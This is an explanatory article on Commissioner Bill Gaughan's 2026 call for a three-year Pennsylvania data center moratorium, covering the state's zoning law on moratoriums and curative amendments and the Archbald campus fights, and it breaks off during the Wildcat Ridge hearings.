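# Bill Gaughan's call for a three-year data center moratorium in Pennsylvania

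## What Gaughan asked for and why

On 17 February 2026, Bill Gaughan, one of the three commissioners of Lackawanna County in northeastern Pennsylvania, sent Governor Josh Shapiro a letter asking for a three-year statewide moratorium on new approvals of large data centers. He asked Shapiro and the General Assembly, Pennsylvania's legislature, to consider a law that would pause approvals while the state studied the industry and wrote rules for it.

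The fullest public account of the letter is *Lackawanna County Commissioner Gaughan asks Shapiro and Pa. legislature*, by WVIA, the region's public broadcaster. A spokesperson for the governor's office said that afternoon that Shapiro had not yet received the letter. Neither its full text nor a reply from Shapiro has appeared in news coverage since. Six months later, on 18 August, Shapiro signed an executive order on data centers that did not impose a moratorium, as WHYY reported in *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development* (2026).

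State Senator Katie Muth, a Democrat whose district covers parts of Berks, Chester and Montgomery counties, proposed a three-year pause in a memo to her colleagues five days before Gaughan called for one. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy dates the memo to 12 February and lists it under the bill Muth introduced in June (*SB 1359*, 2026). Her reasons resembled Gaughan's. According to WVIA's *A pause, more transparency and help for communities* (2026), she wanted time for studies and planning that she thought the state should have finished before the developers arrived. It is unclear whether Gaughan drew on her memo.

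### Data centers and the draw of northeastern Pennsylvania

A data center is a warehouse-like building full of servers, the computers that store files and run programs for people elsewhere. The servers run day and night and give off a lot of heat, so operators often use water to cool them, as WVIA explained in *Data centers*, a report on a January zoning hearing. Developers usually propose several such buildings together, as a campus. The industry calls the largest sites "hyperscale", but the term has no fixed size, so each law or order that uses it has to set its own threshold. The letter, as WVIA described it, covered "large-scale" data centers and gave no figure.

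Data centers held email, photographs and company records long before the current boom, but AI has made them bigger. Individual sites have grown to the length of several football fields. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, from Brookings, attributes this growth to the enormous amounts of computation that companies need to run their AI models, and to their expectation of needing more. American data centers use more than 180 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and one estimate is that they will use 426 by 2030, according to *The data center showdown in Lackawanna County* (2026), an article by an advocacy group, the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy. The article cites the Pew Research Center for current use.

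Developers describe a data center's size by the electric power it needs. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, enough to run roughly 670 household space heaters at once, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. The proposed Wildcat Ridge campus in Archbald, a borough in Lackawanna County, would have put 14 buildings on about 575 acres and needed 1.6 GW. Those figures are from Marcellus Drilling News' *NEPA Town Kills 1.6 GW Wildcat Ridge Data Center Campus, 7-0 Vote* (2026), a gas-industry report on the borough council's decision to reject the project in October. That much power could run a little over a million space heaters. If the campus had drawn 1.6 GW all year, it would have consumed about 14 terawatt-hours, close to 8% of what all U.S. data centers combined use now. Actual consumption would have been lower, since a site seldom runs at full power.

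Power also draws developers to this corner of the state. The Susquehanna-Roseland line, a $1.4 billion high-voltage transmission line, gives them access to bulk electricity, according to McCarthy's *Six data center campuses are planned for just one Pa. borough* (Grist, 2026). The area also has plentiful fiber-optic cable and nearby gas pipelines, and it is within reach of Secaucus, New Jersey, where data centers exchange traffic with one another. Land is cheap. Much of it passed to a few owners when the coal mines closed, which residents suspect also helped attract developers. As a further incentive, the state has exempted data center equipment from sales and use tax since 2021, according to Audacy's *Lawmakers introduce legislation to repeal data center tax breaks, allow moratoriums*.

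Nick Farris, who represented the developer of one Archbald campus, told a hostile crowd in January that the borough was "the best data center site in this area of the country, by far." He added that neighboring towns looked nearly as good and that developers might go to Berwick, about an hour away, if the opposition grew. He meant this as a warning about lost tax revenue, but it is also a fair argument for state action, because a borough that turns a campus away may only move it to another town. A state that pauses alone may likewise move campuses to other states.

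### The county in February 2026

When Gaughan wrote, developers had proposed at least 11 campuses in Lackawanna County, including six in Archbald, a borough of about 7,500 residents. By McCarthy's account, those six would have 51 buildings in total and cover 14% of the borough. One of them would displace a trailer park. Developers planned others in Jessup, Dickson City, and a site straddling Clifton and Covington townships. Pennsylvania had a little over 50 campuses in development, about a fifth of them in Lackawanna County.

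Counts vary by source and month. WVIA reported four campuses in Archbald in one January story and at least five in another. In *Data center regulation or not in Pennsylvania*, John Quigley of the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy also counted 11 in the county but put seven of them in Archbald, without listing them. By August the county total had reached 15, according to WVIA's *Lackawanna County Commissioner wants county to fund $165K study on health impacts* (2026). State Representative Kyle Mullins, whose district includes Archbald, told WVIA (2026) two weeks before the letter that for a while it had felt as if "there was a new proposal every other day."

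Many of these projects had no named user. A developer can buy land, win zoning approval and put up the buildings before any technology company agrees to use them. Archbald's borough manager, Dan Markey, said developers would tell him only things like "You know of this company. You probably use them every day." Some experts suspect that as many as half of all data center proposals are duplicates, filed in several places by developers who plan to build in only one. In August, Shapiro said that only five of more than 100 speculative projects in the state had the permits they would need to operate, as Axios reported in *Shapiro puts new guardrails on Pa. data centers* (2026).

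So Lackawanna County would probably end up with fewer than 11 campuses, which makes Gaughan's case somewhat less urgent. But a council that approves a campus before it has a tenant still has to guess at its water use, noise and exhaust, because the tenant decides how to cool the servers and whether batteries can replace some of the diesel generators.

### The five requests

The letter listed five things for the state to do during the pause. In the order in which WVIA gave them:

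1. Study the industry's energy and water impacts comprehensively, including the cumulative demand of all the projects in a region.
2. Evaluate the effects on the environment and on land use, particularly in places with old industrial land and fragile ecosystems.
3. Develop uniform standards for siting, for setbacks (the minimum distance between a building and its neighbors) and for offsetting the strain on infrastructure.
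4. Examine how to tax data centers, including whether to authorize impact fees or revenue sharing so that host communities receive fair compensation.
5. Prohibit nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) that stop local elected officials from sharing material information about a project with the public, or that otherwise get around the state's transparency and open-meetings principles.

The "cumulative" study in the first request would address a gap in local review. A zoning board hears one application at a time and has little reason to add its water and power demand to that of the campus proposed across the road. In Archbald, where several of the sites adjoin one another, residents would live with the combined effects. But the study would need data that companies keep private. Brookings noted that published estimates of data centers' impacts vary greatly for that reason, and a state study would have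 the same problem unless the law creating it required disclosure.

Impact fees are charges on new development. Pennsylvania created one for the natural gas industry in 2012, with the money going to local governments. In January, Gaughan had asked the county solicitor to find out whether a county could collect such fees from data centers without a new state law. Gaughan's initial reading was that it could not.

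Unlike Gaughan's other requests, the NDA ban requires no research, so the legislature could pass it in any session, with or without a moratorium. The same is arguably true of basic setback rules. The case for stopping approvals rests mainly on the two studies and on any standards and fees based on their findings. The three-year term is hard to judge because Gaughan's reported remarks do not explain why he chose it. When he later proposed a countywide study of air pollution and health, the scientist he wanted to hire expected to finish in three to four months. A statewide review of water, power and land would take longer, and lawmakers would then need time to act on it, but it is not clear that the research alone would take three years.

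### Gaughan's reasons

Gaughan's main argument was that Pennsylvania should regulate data centers before they are built. The state had no comprehensive rules for an industry this large and fast-growing, and legislators were still debating many bills that might supply them. "Why are we putting the cart before the horse?" he asked. "Let's just stop this for three years," he said, proposing to use the time to learn how data centers would affect water, electricity and the environment. Two weeks earlier, Shapiro had announced his own conditions for data center projects, the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) requirements. Gaughan still wanted regulation in place before the county's landscape changed "forever" for a second time.

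Gaughan pointed to the damage coal mining had done in Lackawanna County, where companies dug anthracite, a hard coal that heated homes across the Northeast for over a century, out from under people's houses. He said his great-grandfather had founded the South Scranton Surface Protective Association in the 1900s to challenge the coal industry, at a time when homes were falling into the mines. Nobody had considered the damage beforehand, he said, and "it has literally taken us decades to come out from underneath that." By the time the industry collapsed in the 1960s, Scranton was so undermined that the state's secretary of mining described the city as "sitting on toothpicks," McCarthy wrote.

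The comparison with mining is loose as a forecast, because a data center does not remove the ground beneath a neighborhood and Gaughan offered no evidence that its effects would last as long as a mine's. It is stronger as a point about timing, since the county once let an industry build first and learned of the harm only after the companies had gone. The two industries are also physically connected, because empty mine workings run under parts of Archbald, and the Wildcat Ridge plans included provisions for subsidence.

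Gaughan also cited the Keystone Sanitary Landfill, in the boroughs of Dunmore and Throop, which has taken in vast amounts of garbage from New York and Philadelphia. He granted that the host communities receive money for it and can sometimes afford a new fire truck or police car, but he did not think the money made up for what they lost in land, water and air. He also doubted that anyone yet knew how much tax revenue data centers would bring. In August he said more bluntly, "I think we're done taking everybody else's trash."

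Both comparisons reflect Gaughan's complaint about who benefits from data centers. At a commissioners' meeting in January, which WVIA covered in *Lackawanna County Commissioners offer their thoughts on proposed data center developments*, he said that few people enter data centers, that they employ relatively few permanent workers, and that they serve "people and corporations someplace else." He said he was arguing for balance, not against technology, and that the county needed housing and was trying to keep its young families.

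In a podcast interview on 8 February, Shapiro said that the United States had to beat China in AI and that Pennsylvania's energy production made it unusually well suited to hosting data centers. He agreed that he would not want one close to homes, so he and Gaughan disagreed less about siting than about delay. Gaughan thought that learning more was worth a three-year wait, but for a governor who believed the country was in a race, the wait itself was harmful. Gaughan does not address that harm in his published remarks.

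### The other commissioners and the limits of the office

Neither of Gaughan's colleagues was calling for a pause in January. Chris Chermak said he was neither for nor against data centers. He favored the growth and tax money they could bring to the county, municipalities and school districts, provided they stayed away from neighborhoods, and he suggested the land near the Casey Highway where warehouses already stand. He objected to one site, a stone quarry in Ransom Township that his grandfather and great-grandfather had once run. Thom Welby agreed about the highway but asked how data centers there would affect the water supply and electricity use. He said people were worried about living beside them and about their own power bills.

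All three wanted data centers kept away from homes, but none of them could require it. "The county commissioners have zero authority over the municipality," Chermak said. Each of Lackawanna County's 40 municipalities writes its own zoning, within limits set by state law, and the commissioners cannot overrule a decision that follows it. The county has a regional planning commission that reviews development plans, but Welby, a former state representative, pointed out that it can only make recommendations, which a municipality may legally ignore. He also thought the county would need a new state law to collect anything from data centers beyond ordinary taxes.

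A commissioner can still ask the county's lawyer for advice, propose spending on a study, write to state officials in Harrisburg, and speak at other governments' hearings, as Gaughan did before the Archbald council at Valley View High School. He called this the "bully pulpit", meaning the attention that public office brings, and counted it among commissioners' few tools, along with "the ability to interact with the governor and our state legislators."

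## Who in Pennsylvania can pause development

Lackawanna County's boroughs and townships have the zoning power that its commissioners lack, but they could not have imposed the pause Gaughan wanted either. Pennsylvania's courts do not let a municipality ban a lawful business outright, or stop processing applications for one while studying it. Only the General Assembly can change that, by imposing a pause itself or by letting municipalities impose one.

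### The duty to allow every lawful use

A Pennsylvania municipality that zones its land must allow every lawful use somewhere within its borders. The state Supreme Court developed this exclusionary zoning rule in a series of cases. In *Exton Quarries* (1967), it struck down a township's ban on quarrying, and in *Appeal of Girsh* (1970), it ruled against a township that had made no provision for apartments. The court extended the rule in *Surrick* (1977), holding that a township could not satisfy it by setting aside a token amount of land for apartments. In *Fernley* (1985), it held that a township could not defend a total ban on apartments by arguing that it would see little growth.

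It is settled law that a community cannot simply ban data centers. Brendan O'Donnell, a Pittsburgh lawyer whose firm represents landowners and developers, cites these four cases for that rule in Houston Harbaugh's *Pennsylvania Doesn't Need a Data Center Moratorium*. PennFuture, an environmental group far less friendly to the industry, agrees. Its guide for local officials, *Data Centers and Gas-Fired Power Plants*, adds that a municipality cannot get around the rule with restrictions that make a use effectively impossible to build.

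A developer enforces the rule through a substantive validity challenge, a claim that the ordinance itself is unlawful. According to Meyer and Kohut, a developer who wins is generally entitled to build on the site it has chosen, whatever the zoning there. A company that owned land in a residential district could build a data center there. It still could not build whatever it liked, but the municipality would lose control over location, which is much of the purpose of zoning. The municipal lawyers Walko and Skovdal describe the risk similarly in *Uniformity vs. Authority*.

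An old ordinance that does not mention data centers is therefore a legal risk for a municipality, because a developer can argue that it excludes them, even if nobody intended that. Municipalities with newer rules can still face challenges. Clifton Township, in Lackawanna County, adopted data center zoning in May 2025, and its zoning board found that November that the ordinance allowed data centers. In July 2026, the developer 1778 Rich Pike LLC challenged the zoning again and submitted its own amendment, WVIA reported.

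### Why a township cannot call a time-out

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled out local moratoriums in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001). Hellam Township, in York County, wanted to revise its comprehensive plan, which sets out how a municipality intends to grow. On 20 July 1995 its supervisors froze new residential subdivisions and land development for a year, along with commercial and industrial projects that the existing public sewer system could not serve. They wanted to stop developers from using the old rules to build what the new ones might forbid. The new rules had not taken effect when the year ended, so the supervisors extended the freeze by two months.

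During the extension, two landowners, Irvin Naylor and Harry Fox Jr., and a company called Valley Acres submitted preliminary plans for their land, about two weeks before new rules took effect. The township's zoning officer rejected the plans because they did not comply with the pending rules, and added that the moratorium would have blocked them anyway. The landowners asked a court to declare the moratorium invalid. They lost at trial and again in Commonwealth Court, which hears appeals in local government cases. Both courts reasoned that a township with the power to plan its development must also have the power to pause development while it plans.

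The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Zappala's majority opinion said that municipalities have only the powers that the legislature grants expressly or by necessary implication. Both sides agreed that the Municipalities Planning Code (MPC), the state law that gives townships and boroughs their zoning powers, does not mention moratoriums, so the court had to decide whether the code implied a power to impose them. The majority found that the power to write zoning rules does not necessarily include the power to suspend development. It noted that when the legislature wanted to give municipalities time to repair their zoning, through the curative amendment, it did so expressly and set a limit of 180 days.

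The majority also relied on two older cases that treated halting development as a separate power from regulating it. In *Kline v. Harrisburg* (1949), the city had blocked an apartment building with an "interim" ordinance while it worked on a new zoning plan. The court sided with the property owners but said the legislature could authorize such ordinances "with proper safeguards." In *Boron Oil v. Kimple* (1971), which concerned a gas station, the court warned that a growing municipality could not declare a "time out" on all development. Half a century after *Kline*, the legislature still had not authorized interim ordinances. The majority acknowledged that courts in many other states had approved moratoriums without express language in their planning laws, but it found those cases unpersuasive because each rested on its own state's law. It left the decision on whether to allow moratoriums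 to the General Assembly.

Justice Newman dissented. She thought the power to pause was implicit in the MPC's broad grants of authority, and she agreed with the trial court that a freeze was a logical way to make new subdivisions fit a plan still under revision.

The legislature can undo *Naylor* with an ordinary law because the decision interprets a statute and does not hold that moratoriums are unconstitutional. The warning in *Boron* has a constitutional tone, but it concerned a municipality stopping all development. A legislature pausing one industry would be a different case.

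Muncy Township, in Lycoming County, adopted a moratorium anyway. In spring 2026 its supervisors passed a resolution barring the township from accepting, processing, reviewing or approving data center applications for nine months, or until it adopted zoning for data centers. They also decided, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Muncy Township passes 9-month moratorium on data centers* (2026), that no application would count as filed until the township's part-time secretary, who had nine posted office hours a week, had accepted and logged it.

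A local developer, Danko Holdings II, had meanwhile applied for permission to build a data center. The MPC gives a municipality 60 days to hold a hearing. If it doesn't, the developer can claim "deemed approval", meaning approval by default. The township neither held a hearing nor obtained an extension. Crossley (2026) reported in *Legal notice claims deemed approval for Muncy Township data center* that the developer published a notice in July claiming it had approval.

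The township's solicitor, Joseph Orso, says the developer skipped a required first step, a request to the zoning officer, in its rush to file before the moratorium (Crossley, 2026, *Muncy Township solicitor believes data center developer skipped step in process*). Two neighbors have also appealed the deemed approval, and a county judge recently let their appeal proceed (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, 2026, *Judge says appeal of Muncy Township data center's 'deemed approval' can move*). The developer may still lose, but a township that relies on a moratorium it has no power to impose takes a serious risk, because the MPC's deadlines keep running.

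### The curative amendment

Under section 609.2 of the MPC, a municipality can still gain some time by declaring its own zoning invalid and then repairing it. Montgomery Township, in the Philadelphia suburbs, began this process in late March 2026, though no lawsuit had forced it to. Its ordinance neither defined nor permitted data centers, and its solicitor had raised legal concerns about the omission. The supervisors voted to declare that part of the ordinance "substantively invalid", according to Di Domizio's *Montgomery Township moves to fix zoning gap on data centers*.

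Within 30 days of the declaration, the municipality must pass a resolution that specifies what is wrong with its ordinance, such as a use it omits, and begin work on an amendment. Within 180 days of the declaration, it must enact the amendment or reaffirm the old ordinance. The text published by the Pennsylvania General Assembly also requires a public hearing, and where a county has a planning agency, the municipality must send it the draft at least 30 days before the hearing. That leaves less than five months for drafting. Montgomery Township's deadline fell in the second half of September. The township planned to decide where data centers could go and to set rules on setbacks, building size, noise and infrastructure.

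In the meantime, the municipality does not have to consider a landowner's proposal to fix the same defect. O'Donnell calls this protection significant in Houston Harbaugh's *Proactive Zoning in Pennsylvania*. If the municipality finishes on time, landowners also lose any right to a remedy based on the old defect.

Section 609.2 protects a municipality from challenges to its zoning and from landowners' proposed amendments, but it does not suspend ordinary applications under the parts of the ordinance that still stand. If a data center qualifies as a permitted use in an industrial district, the developer can apply to build it there, and after *Naylor* a court is unlikely to read a wider freeze into the statute. Even so, local officials and newspapers often describe the process as a general halt. When Center Township, in Butler County, used it in June, Butler Eagle's *Center Township places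 moratorium on data center development* (2026) said that the vote stopped any data center development for 180 days.

A county planning director told a conference in April that professional help with a data center amendment costs between $30,000 and $150,000, more than many small municipalities can afford. Development Docket reported the estimate in *Pennsylvania township supervisors urge colleagues statewide to adopt data-center zoning* (2026), a summary of a Pennsylvania Capital-Star report.

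### The race to file

New zoning generally does not apply to development applications already filed. Section 508(4) of the MPC entitles the applicant to a decision under the rules in force on the day of filing. *53 Pa. Stat. § 10917* gives the same protection to projects that need a conditional use or special exception, which municipalities grant only after a hearing.

The protection holds even when the municipality has already announced the new rules. Pennsylvania's "pending ordinance doctrine" lets a municipality refuse a building permit for a use that a proposed ordinance would forbid, but it does not cover land development applications, as The Legal Intelligencer explained in an article on the *Jaindl* case. In that case, a company applied to build a warehouse in Greene Township, Franklin County, where the zoning allowed warehouses. The township had already advertised a rezoning that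 would no longer allow them, and its zoning officer denied the application under the new rules. Commonwealth Court sided with the company in 2022, according to National Law Review's *Commonwealth Court Restricts the Pending Ordinance Doctrine*.

Any public step toward new zoning therefore gives developers a reason to file quickly. Upper Merion Township, in Montgomery County, brought in a planner, heard from residents and sought advice from Loudoun County, Virginia, while drafting what its vice chair called a "very solid ordinance." Ten days before the supervisors were due to adopt it, a developer filed nearly a dozen data center proposals on land zoned for offices and industry. According to Development Docket, the new ordinance will not apply to them.

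That account does not mention a curative amendment, and one might not have helped. A declaration of invalidity would have held off later challenges to the township's zoning, but section 508(4) would still have protected applications filed before the new ordinance took effect.

Filing early does not guarantee approval, since a project still has to meet the old rules. In August, Upper Merion's supervisors denied plans by the developer Brian O'Neill for a data center complex on five properties. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that O'Neill had sued the township the day before, claiming that it had refused him an extension he was entitled to and had treated him unfairly. He can appeal the denial. It is unclear whether these plans were among the proposals filed just before the new ordinance.

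### Whether the existing tool is enough

O'Donnell argues that the curative amendment makes a moratorium unnecessary. He calls it "the lawful version of the pause" that municipalities otherwise lack after *Naylor*. It is already part of Pennsylvania law, it leaves the decision to people who know the local roads and water supply, and it must end in an ordinance that allows data centers somewhere. He says a statewide freeze would treat every site alike, stopping both a project that might strain a town's water and one on an abandoned mill site with spare power and no close neighbors.

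State Representative Paul Friel, a Chester County Democrat, thinks the tool is too weak and has sponsored a bill that would let municipalities pause applications for up to 180 days. In Pennsylvania House Democrats' *New bill would create critical pause button for data center development*, he objects that a municipality must declare its own law invalid to use the tool, that a developer can block the process by filing first, and that a municipality can use the tool only once every three years.

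The declaration puts on record that the zoning is defective, and the MPC cuts off landowners' claims only if the municipality completes the procedure. A township that missed the 180-day deadline would have given developers an admission to use against it.

Friel's office says that a developer can block the process at any time before the municipality enacts its amendment. This is true of ordinary development applications, which were the problem in Upper Merion, but not of all validity challenges. A challenge filed before the declaration blocks the process, as O'Donnell acknowledges, citing a 1980 Commonwealth Court decision, but the declaration holds off later challenges on the same grounds.

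O'Donnell also describes the three-year limit more narrowly than the statute does, as a bar on using the procedure again for the same deficiency. Under the statute, a municipality that has used the procedure may not use it again for 36 months, unless a new law or appellate decision imposes a new duty. On that wording, a township that used the procedure in 2025 to amend its zoning for solar farms could not use it for data centers until 2028.

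O'Donnell's case is strongest for a township that acts before any developer has shown interest and can pay for the drafting. Friel's is stronger where developers are already buying land, as they were in Lackawanna County. Neither man's preferred tool would meet Gaughan's main request. A township cannot practically study a region's combined water and power demand in 180 days, and it must still allow data centers after rewriting its zoning.

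### What a county can do

Pennsylvania's counties have even less power over development than its townships. Under section 602 of the MPC, a county can zone land only in municipalities that have no zoning ordinance, and the county's ordinance stops applying in a municipality once it adopts its own. Since Lackawanna County's 40 municipalities each write their own zoning, its commissioners could not have imposed a pause even if *Naylor* had been decided the other way.

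Franklin County, in the south of the state, tells residents that it cannot ban lawful land uses, enact moratoriums or override municipal zoning. Instead, according to the county's *Data Center Ordinance*, the commissioners amended its subdivision and land development ordinance in May 2026. That ordinance sets standards for how developers divide and build on land. Data center developers must now meet noise limits, study the effects on water, verify their electrical service and set aside money for eventual demolition. But such county rules apply only where a municipality has none, and 21 of Franklin's 22 municipalities have their own. The amendment therefore binds developers in only one municipality and serves as a model for the others.

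The three commissioners of Montour County, in central Pennsylvania, took the opposite view of their powers and voted on 18 November 2025 for a 180-day moratorium on accepting, processing or approving data center applications, permits and rezonings. The county's *November 18, 2025 Meeting Minutes* (2025) attribute the moratorium to a committee's need for time to finish a data center ordinance, but cite no legal authority for it. They also record that no data center applications were pending. The county's zoning covered only three townships and one borough.

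The resolution probably had no legal force against a developer who challenged it. The MPC counts a county as a municipality, so *Naylor* should apply to it, and the minutes show no declaration of invalidity that could have turned the moratorium into a curative amendment. The commissioners did not apply the moratorium strictly. In February, while it was still running, they considered a request by the power company Talen Energy to rezone more than 800 acres of farmland and unanimously denied it, according to Inside Climate News' *Pennsylvania County Denies Rezoning Plan That Would Have Allowed a Data Center*. The denial did more to stop a project than the moratorium had. The moratorium's 180 days were due to end around 17 May, according to the inventory *Pennsylvania Moratoria* (2026), and by late April the county was preparing permanent rules that would allow data centers in its industrial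 district, subject to a hearing.

A county with zoning power can use the curative amendment. According to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Lycoming County declares data center ordinance invalid* (2026), Lycoming County's commissioners declared their own data center zoning invalid in June 2026, but the new rules would apply only to the 19 municipalities that pay the county to handle their planning and zoning. Those municipalities did not include Muncy Township.

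Municipalities that zone jointly can also share the duty to allow every lawful use, so a data center district in one can satisfy the rule for all, as Lycoming's planning solicitor explained in *Data center talks dominate Lycoming County Planning Commission meeting* (Crossley, 2026). In Lackawanna County, neighboring boroughs could in principle steer data centers to the highway land that two of the commissioners favored, but they would have to agree on it first. A joint ordinance would not undo applications that developers had already filed.

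### What would limit the state

The General Assembly wrote the MPC and can amend it, so *Naylor* does not prevent it from pausing development. Even O'Donnell, who opposes a statewide pause, accepts that the legislature could impose one. It could also speed up data center development. Walko and Skovdal describe a Senate bill that would give a municipality 30 days to decide on an ordinary permit for a data center of 50 MW or more, and 120 days to decide on a conditional use. If the municipality missed the deadline, the application would be approved automatically.

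A statewide pause would still have to satisfy the state and federal constitutions. No Pennsylvania court has ruled on a statewide data center moratorium, so the outcome of a challenge is uncertain. Developers could invoke the exclusionary zoning rule, which rests on constitutional protection for property as well as on the MPC. They could argue that if a township may not exclude data centers at all, the state may not exclude them for three years. The state would answer that the cases concerned permanent exclusions and that a pause with an end date is different, which seems the better argument but is untested.

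Landowners could also claim that a pause takes their property without compensation. The main precedent is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe. The court held that a temporary moratorium is not automatically a taking. Judges must weigh the circumstances, including the economic harm to owners and their reasonable expectations when they invested. The court also suggested that a moratorium longer than a year might deserve special skepticism.

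Gaughan's three-year moratorium would last four months longer than the Tahoe freeze. But the Tahoe freeze barred nearly all construction on the affected land, while a Pennsylvania owner who could not build a data center could still build a warehouse or sell to someone who would. A blanket takings claim would therefore probably fail, though an individual owner with unusually large losses might have a stronger one.

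Developers who have already filed would have a stronger complaint but might still lose, because the MPC is what protects pending applications and the legislature can change it. Pennsylvania courts give firmer protection to a developer who has obtained a permit and spent money in good faith reliance on it. A law that halted projects already under construction would therefore be much easier to challenge in court than one that stopped new approvals. Senator Katie Muth's bill for a statewide moratorium, SB 1359, would bar approvals regardless of when the developer applied, so its passage would probably lead to a lawsuit over pending applications.

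Pennsylvania's constitution also forbids special laws, which single out particular people, places or businesses when a general law would do. The legislature may still treat an industry differently if a real difference justifies it. In *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth* (2016), the state Supreme Court struck down parts of the 2012 gas impact fee law because they gave the industry special treatment. A moratorium would burden an industry rather than favor it, but developers could make a similar argument. The state would have to show that large data centers differ from other heavy users of power and water in ways that justify pausing only their development. Findings about their size and growth rate would help, as would a threshold tied to those findings.

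The state's Environmental Rights Amendment would probably help a moratorium's defenders. It gives Pennsylvanians a right to clean air and pure water and makes the state a trustee of public natural resources. In an earlier *Robinson Township* decision, in 2013, three justices relied on it when they voted to strike down provisions of the same gas law that forced municipalities to accept drilling. The amendment does not require a moratorium, and courts have not settled how far it limits decisions about data centers. On 25 September 2026, Muncy Township, several residents and an environmental group asked Commonwealth Court to strike down the MPC's deemed approval provisions, the Williamsport Sun-Gazette reported. They argue that approval without a hearing violates due process and the amendment. Orso has said that the case could take around five years if it reaches the state Supreme Court, which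 is longer than the pause Gaughan proposed.

Congress could override a state moratorium by passing a conflicting law. A president generally cannot do so by executive order alone. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his advisers to draft legislation overriding many state AI laws, but he told them not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The order did not itself prevent states from pausing data center construction.

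## What the county and its boroughs did without a pause

While Gaughan's request to the state was pending, he looked for rules the county could pass itself, and the boroughs kept deciding applications one at a time. By early December 2026, Archbald's council had refused two campuses that accounted for 32 of the 51 buildings proposed there. Both refusals went to appeal. In nearby Olyphant, the council settled with its developer for $101 million.

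### Gaughan's air and health proposals

On 4 March, Gaughan asked the county solicitor, Paul James Walker, whether the county could adopt an air quality ordinance stricter than the state and federal minimums. He was concerned about the diesel generators that data centers keep for power failures. According to WVIA's *Gaughan seeks air quality ordinance to protect Lackawanna County residents*, he asked whether the county could require developers of large sites to submit a study of cumulative air impacts to its planning department before approval. He also asked about limiting when and how operators test generators, and about larger setbacks near schools, hospitals, childcare centers and homes.

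Archbald residents had asked for such an ordinance, and the borough council's agenda for 18 February included a motion to have the solicitor draft one. Gaughan also relied on a report by Community & Environmental Defense Services, a Maryland organization that surveyed people living near 33 data centers in 25 states. He cited its finding that a single data center could endanger the health of people a little over half a mile away, although a survey of neighbors is weak evidence for that distance on its own.

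Gaughan believed that local governments may set air standards stricter than the minimums. Pennsylvania's Air Pollution Control Act does let counties and municipalities pass air pollution ordinances at least as strict as state law, and that power would probably cover limits on generator testing. The county's power to require setbacks is more doubtful because its municipalities control zoning. The county might be able to demand an air study, but a borough council would still decide the application.

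Gaughan also proposed an independent health-impact assessment of the planned campuses and their related infrastructure. It would examine their cumulative effects on residents, parks, schools and housing, according to Audacy's *Commissioner Gaughan calls for independent health study on data centers*. He pointed to a study of fine-particle pollution from the on-site power systems at one large data center in Loudoun County, Virginia. The county needs no authority over land use or air quality to commission a study, only money and the votes of two of the three commissioners. In August, WVIA reported a price of $165,000. The study could not stop a project, but a council could consider it as evidence.

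There is no public report that the commissioners adopted the ordinance or paid for the study.

### Archbald's new zoning and new council

On 8 January 2025, Cornell Realty Management, a Brooklyn company, became the first data center developer to answer questions at a public meeting in Archbald. Council member Erin Owen told WVIA she was not concerned at the time because the developers had not explained how large the projects would be.

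On 24 November 2025, the council adopted a zoning overlay, a set of rules for particular areas added to the existing zoning. The overlay created four zones for data centers and set conditions for building in them. The same proposal had failed in October because nobody seconded it. In November, four of the seven members voted for it, Audacy reported, and Owen voted against. A speaker from the Archbald Neighborhood Association told the council that landowners and developers had "dictated" the amendment, according to WVIA.

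The overlay gave Archbald some protection against a claim under the exclusionary zoning rule, because it gave data centers a lawful place in the borough. It also limited the council's grounds for refusing one. In Pennsylvania, a developer who applies for a conditional use and shows that the project meets the ordinance's specific requirements is entitled to approval, unless opponents prove that it would do unusual harm to public health, safety or welfare, which takes more than general opposition to data centers.

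Three new members joined the council in early 2026, and on 18 March it replaced its president, Dave Moran, with one of them, Louis Rapoch, according to DeSmog's *Pennsylvania Town Votes Buzzer-Beater ‘No’ on Data Center Mega-Project* (2026). Of the seven members in March, only Rapoch, Owen and Joseph Altier were still on the council by August. At the 18 March meeting, council member Marie Andreoli praised the residents who kept turning up and urged them to "do the same thing to the people who are higher than us", WVIA reported.

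### Project Scott

The first campus Archbald refused was Project Scott, 18 buildings on 400 acres beside Staback Park. Archbald I LLC was developing it with Provident Realty Advisors. Provident was only starting to build its first multi-building data center complex, in Texas, according to DeSmog's *Data Centers Are Poised to Engulf a Pennsylvania Town* (2026).

The borough had scheduled a hearing for 23 March but canceled it minutes before the start. The newspaper notice required by state law had not run properly in the Scranton Times-Tribune, although officials had submitted it earlier that month and had confirmation of receipt, according to Audacy's *Improper advertising cancels major Archbald data center hearing*. The council had until 27 March to act, or the application would be approved automatically. That afternoon it voted 5-0 to deny the permit, with two members absent, and cited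 an incomplete record in its written decision, WVIA reported. That reason may be hard to defend in court, since the hearing the borough canceled was one chance to complete the record.

The developer soon published a notice claiming that it had gained approval by default on 31 March because the council had not finished its hearing by the state deadline. The borough can contest that claim in county court, according to Audacy's *Developer claims "deemed approval" for Archbald data center*. An appeal against the denial had also been filed by 24 April, according to Stop Archbald Data Centers, the residents' group opposing the campuses.

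The developer could also try to revive an application it filed in October 2025, since the filing predates the zoning overlay. DeSmog reported that the application was for 22 buildings on two sites and did not need a special council vote.

### Wildcat Ridge

Cornell's Wildcat Ridge campus got a much fuller hearing. In November 2025, WVIA described it as a $2.1 billion project with 14 three-story buildings on nearly 400 acres of mountainside. The site had grown to 578 acres by the time the council voted, according to WVIA's *Archbald council unanimously denies zoning for hyperscale data center campus in borough* (Bolus, 2026). Besides 1.6 GW of power, the campus would have needed more than 3.3 million gallons of water (about five Olympic swimming pools) a day in summer, Marcellus Drilling News reported. It would have had 588 diesel backup generators, or 42 for each building. Stop Archbald Data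 Centers says the developer would have cleared 200 acres of forest.

The council held nine hearings between 28 January and 9 September. At the first, Cornell had no end user for the buildings, according to WVIA. Cornell brought in experts on water use, economic impact, traffic and noise, but opponents and council members said they found flaws in most of the studies. In July, the opponents presented their own public health researcher and sound consultant.

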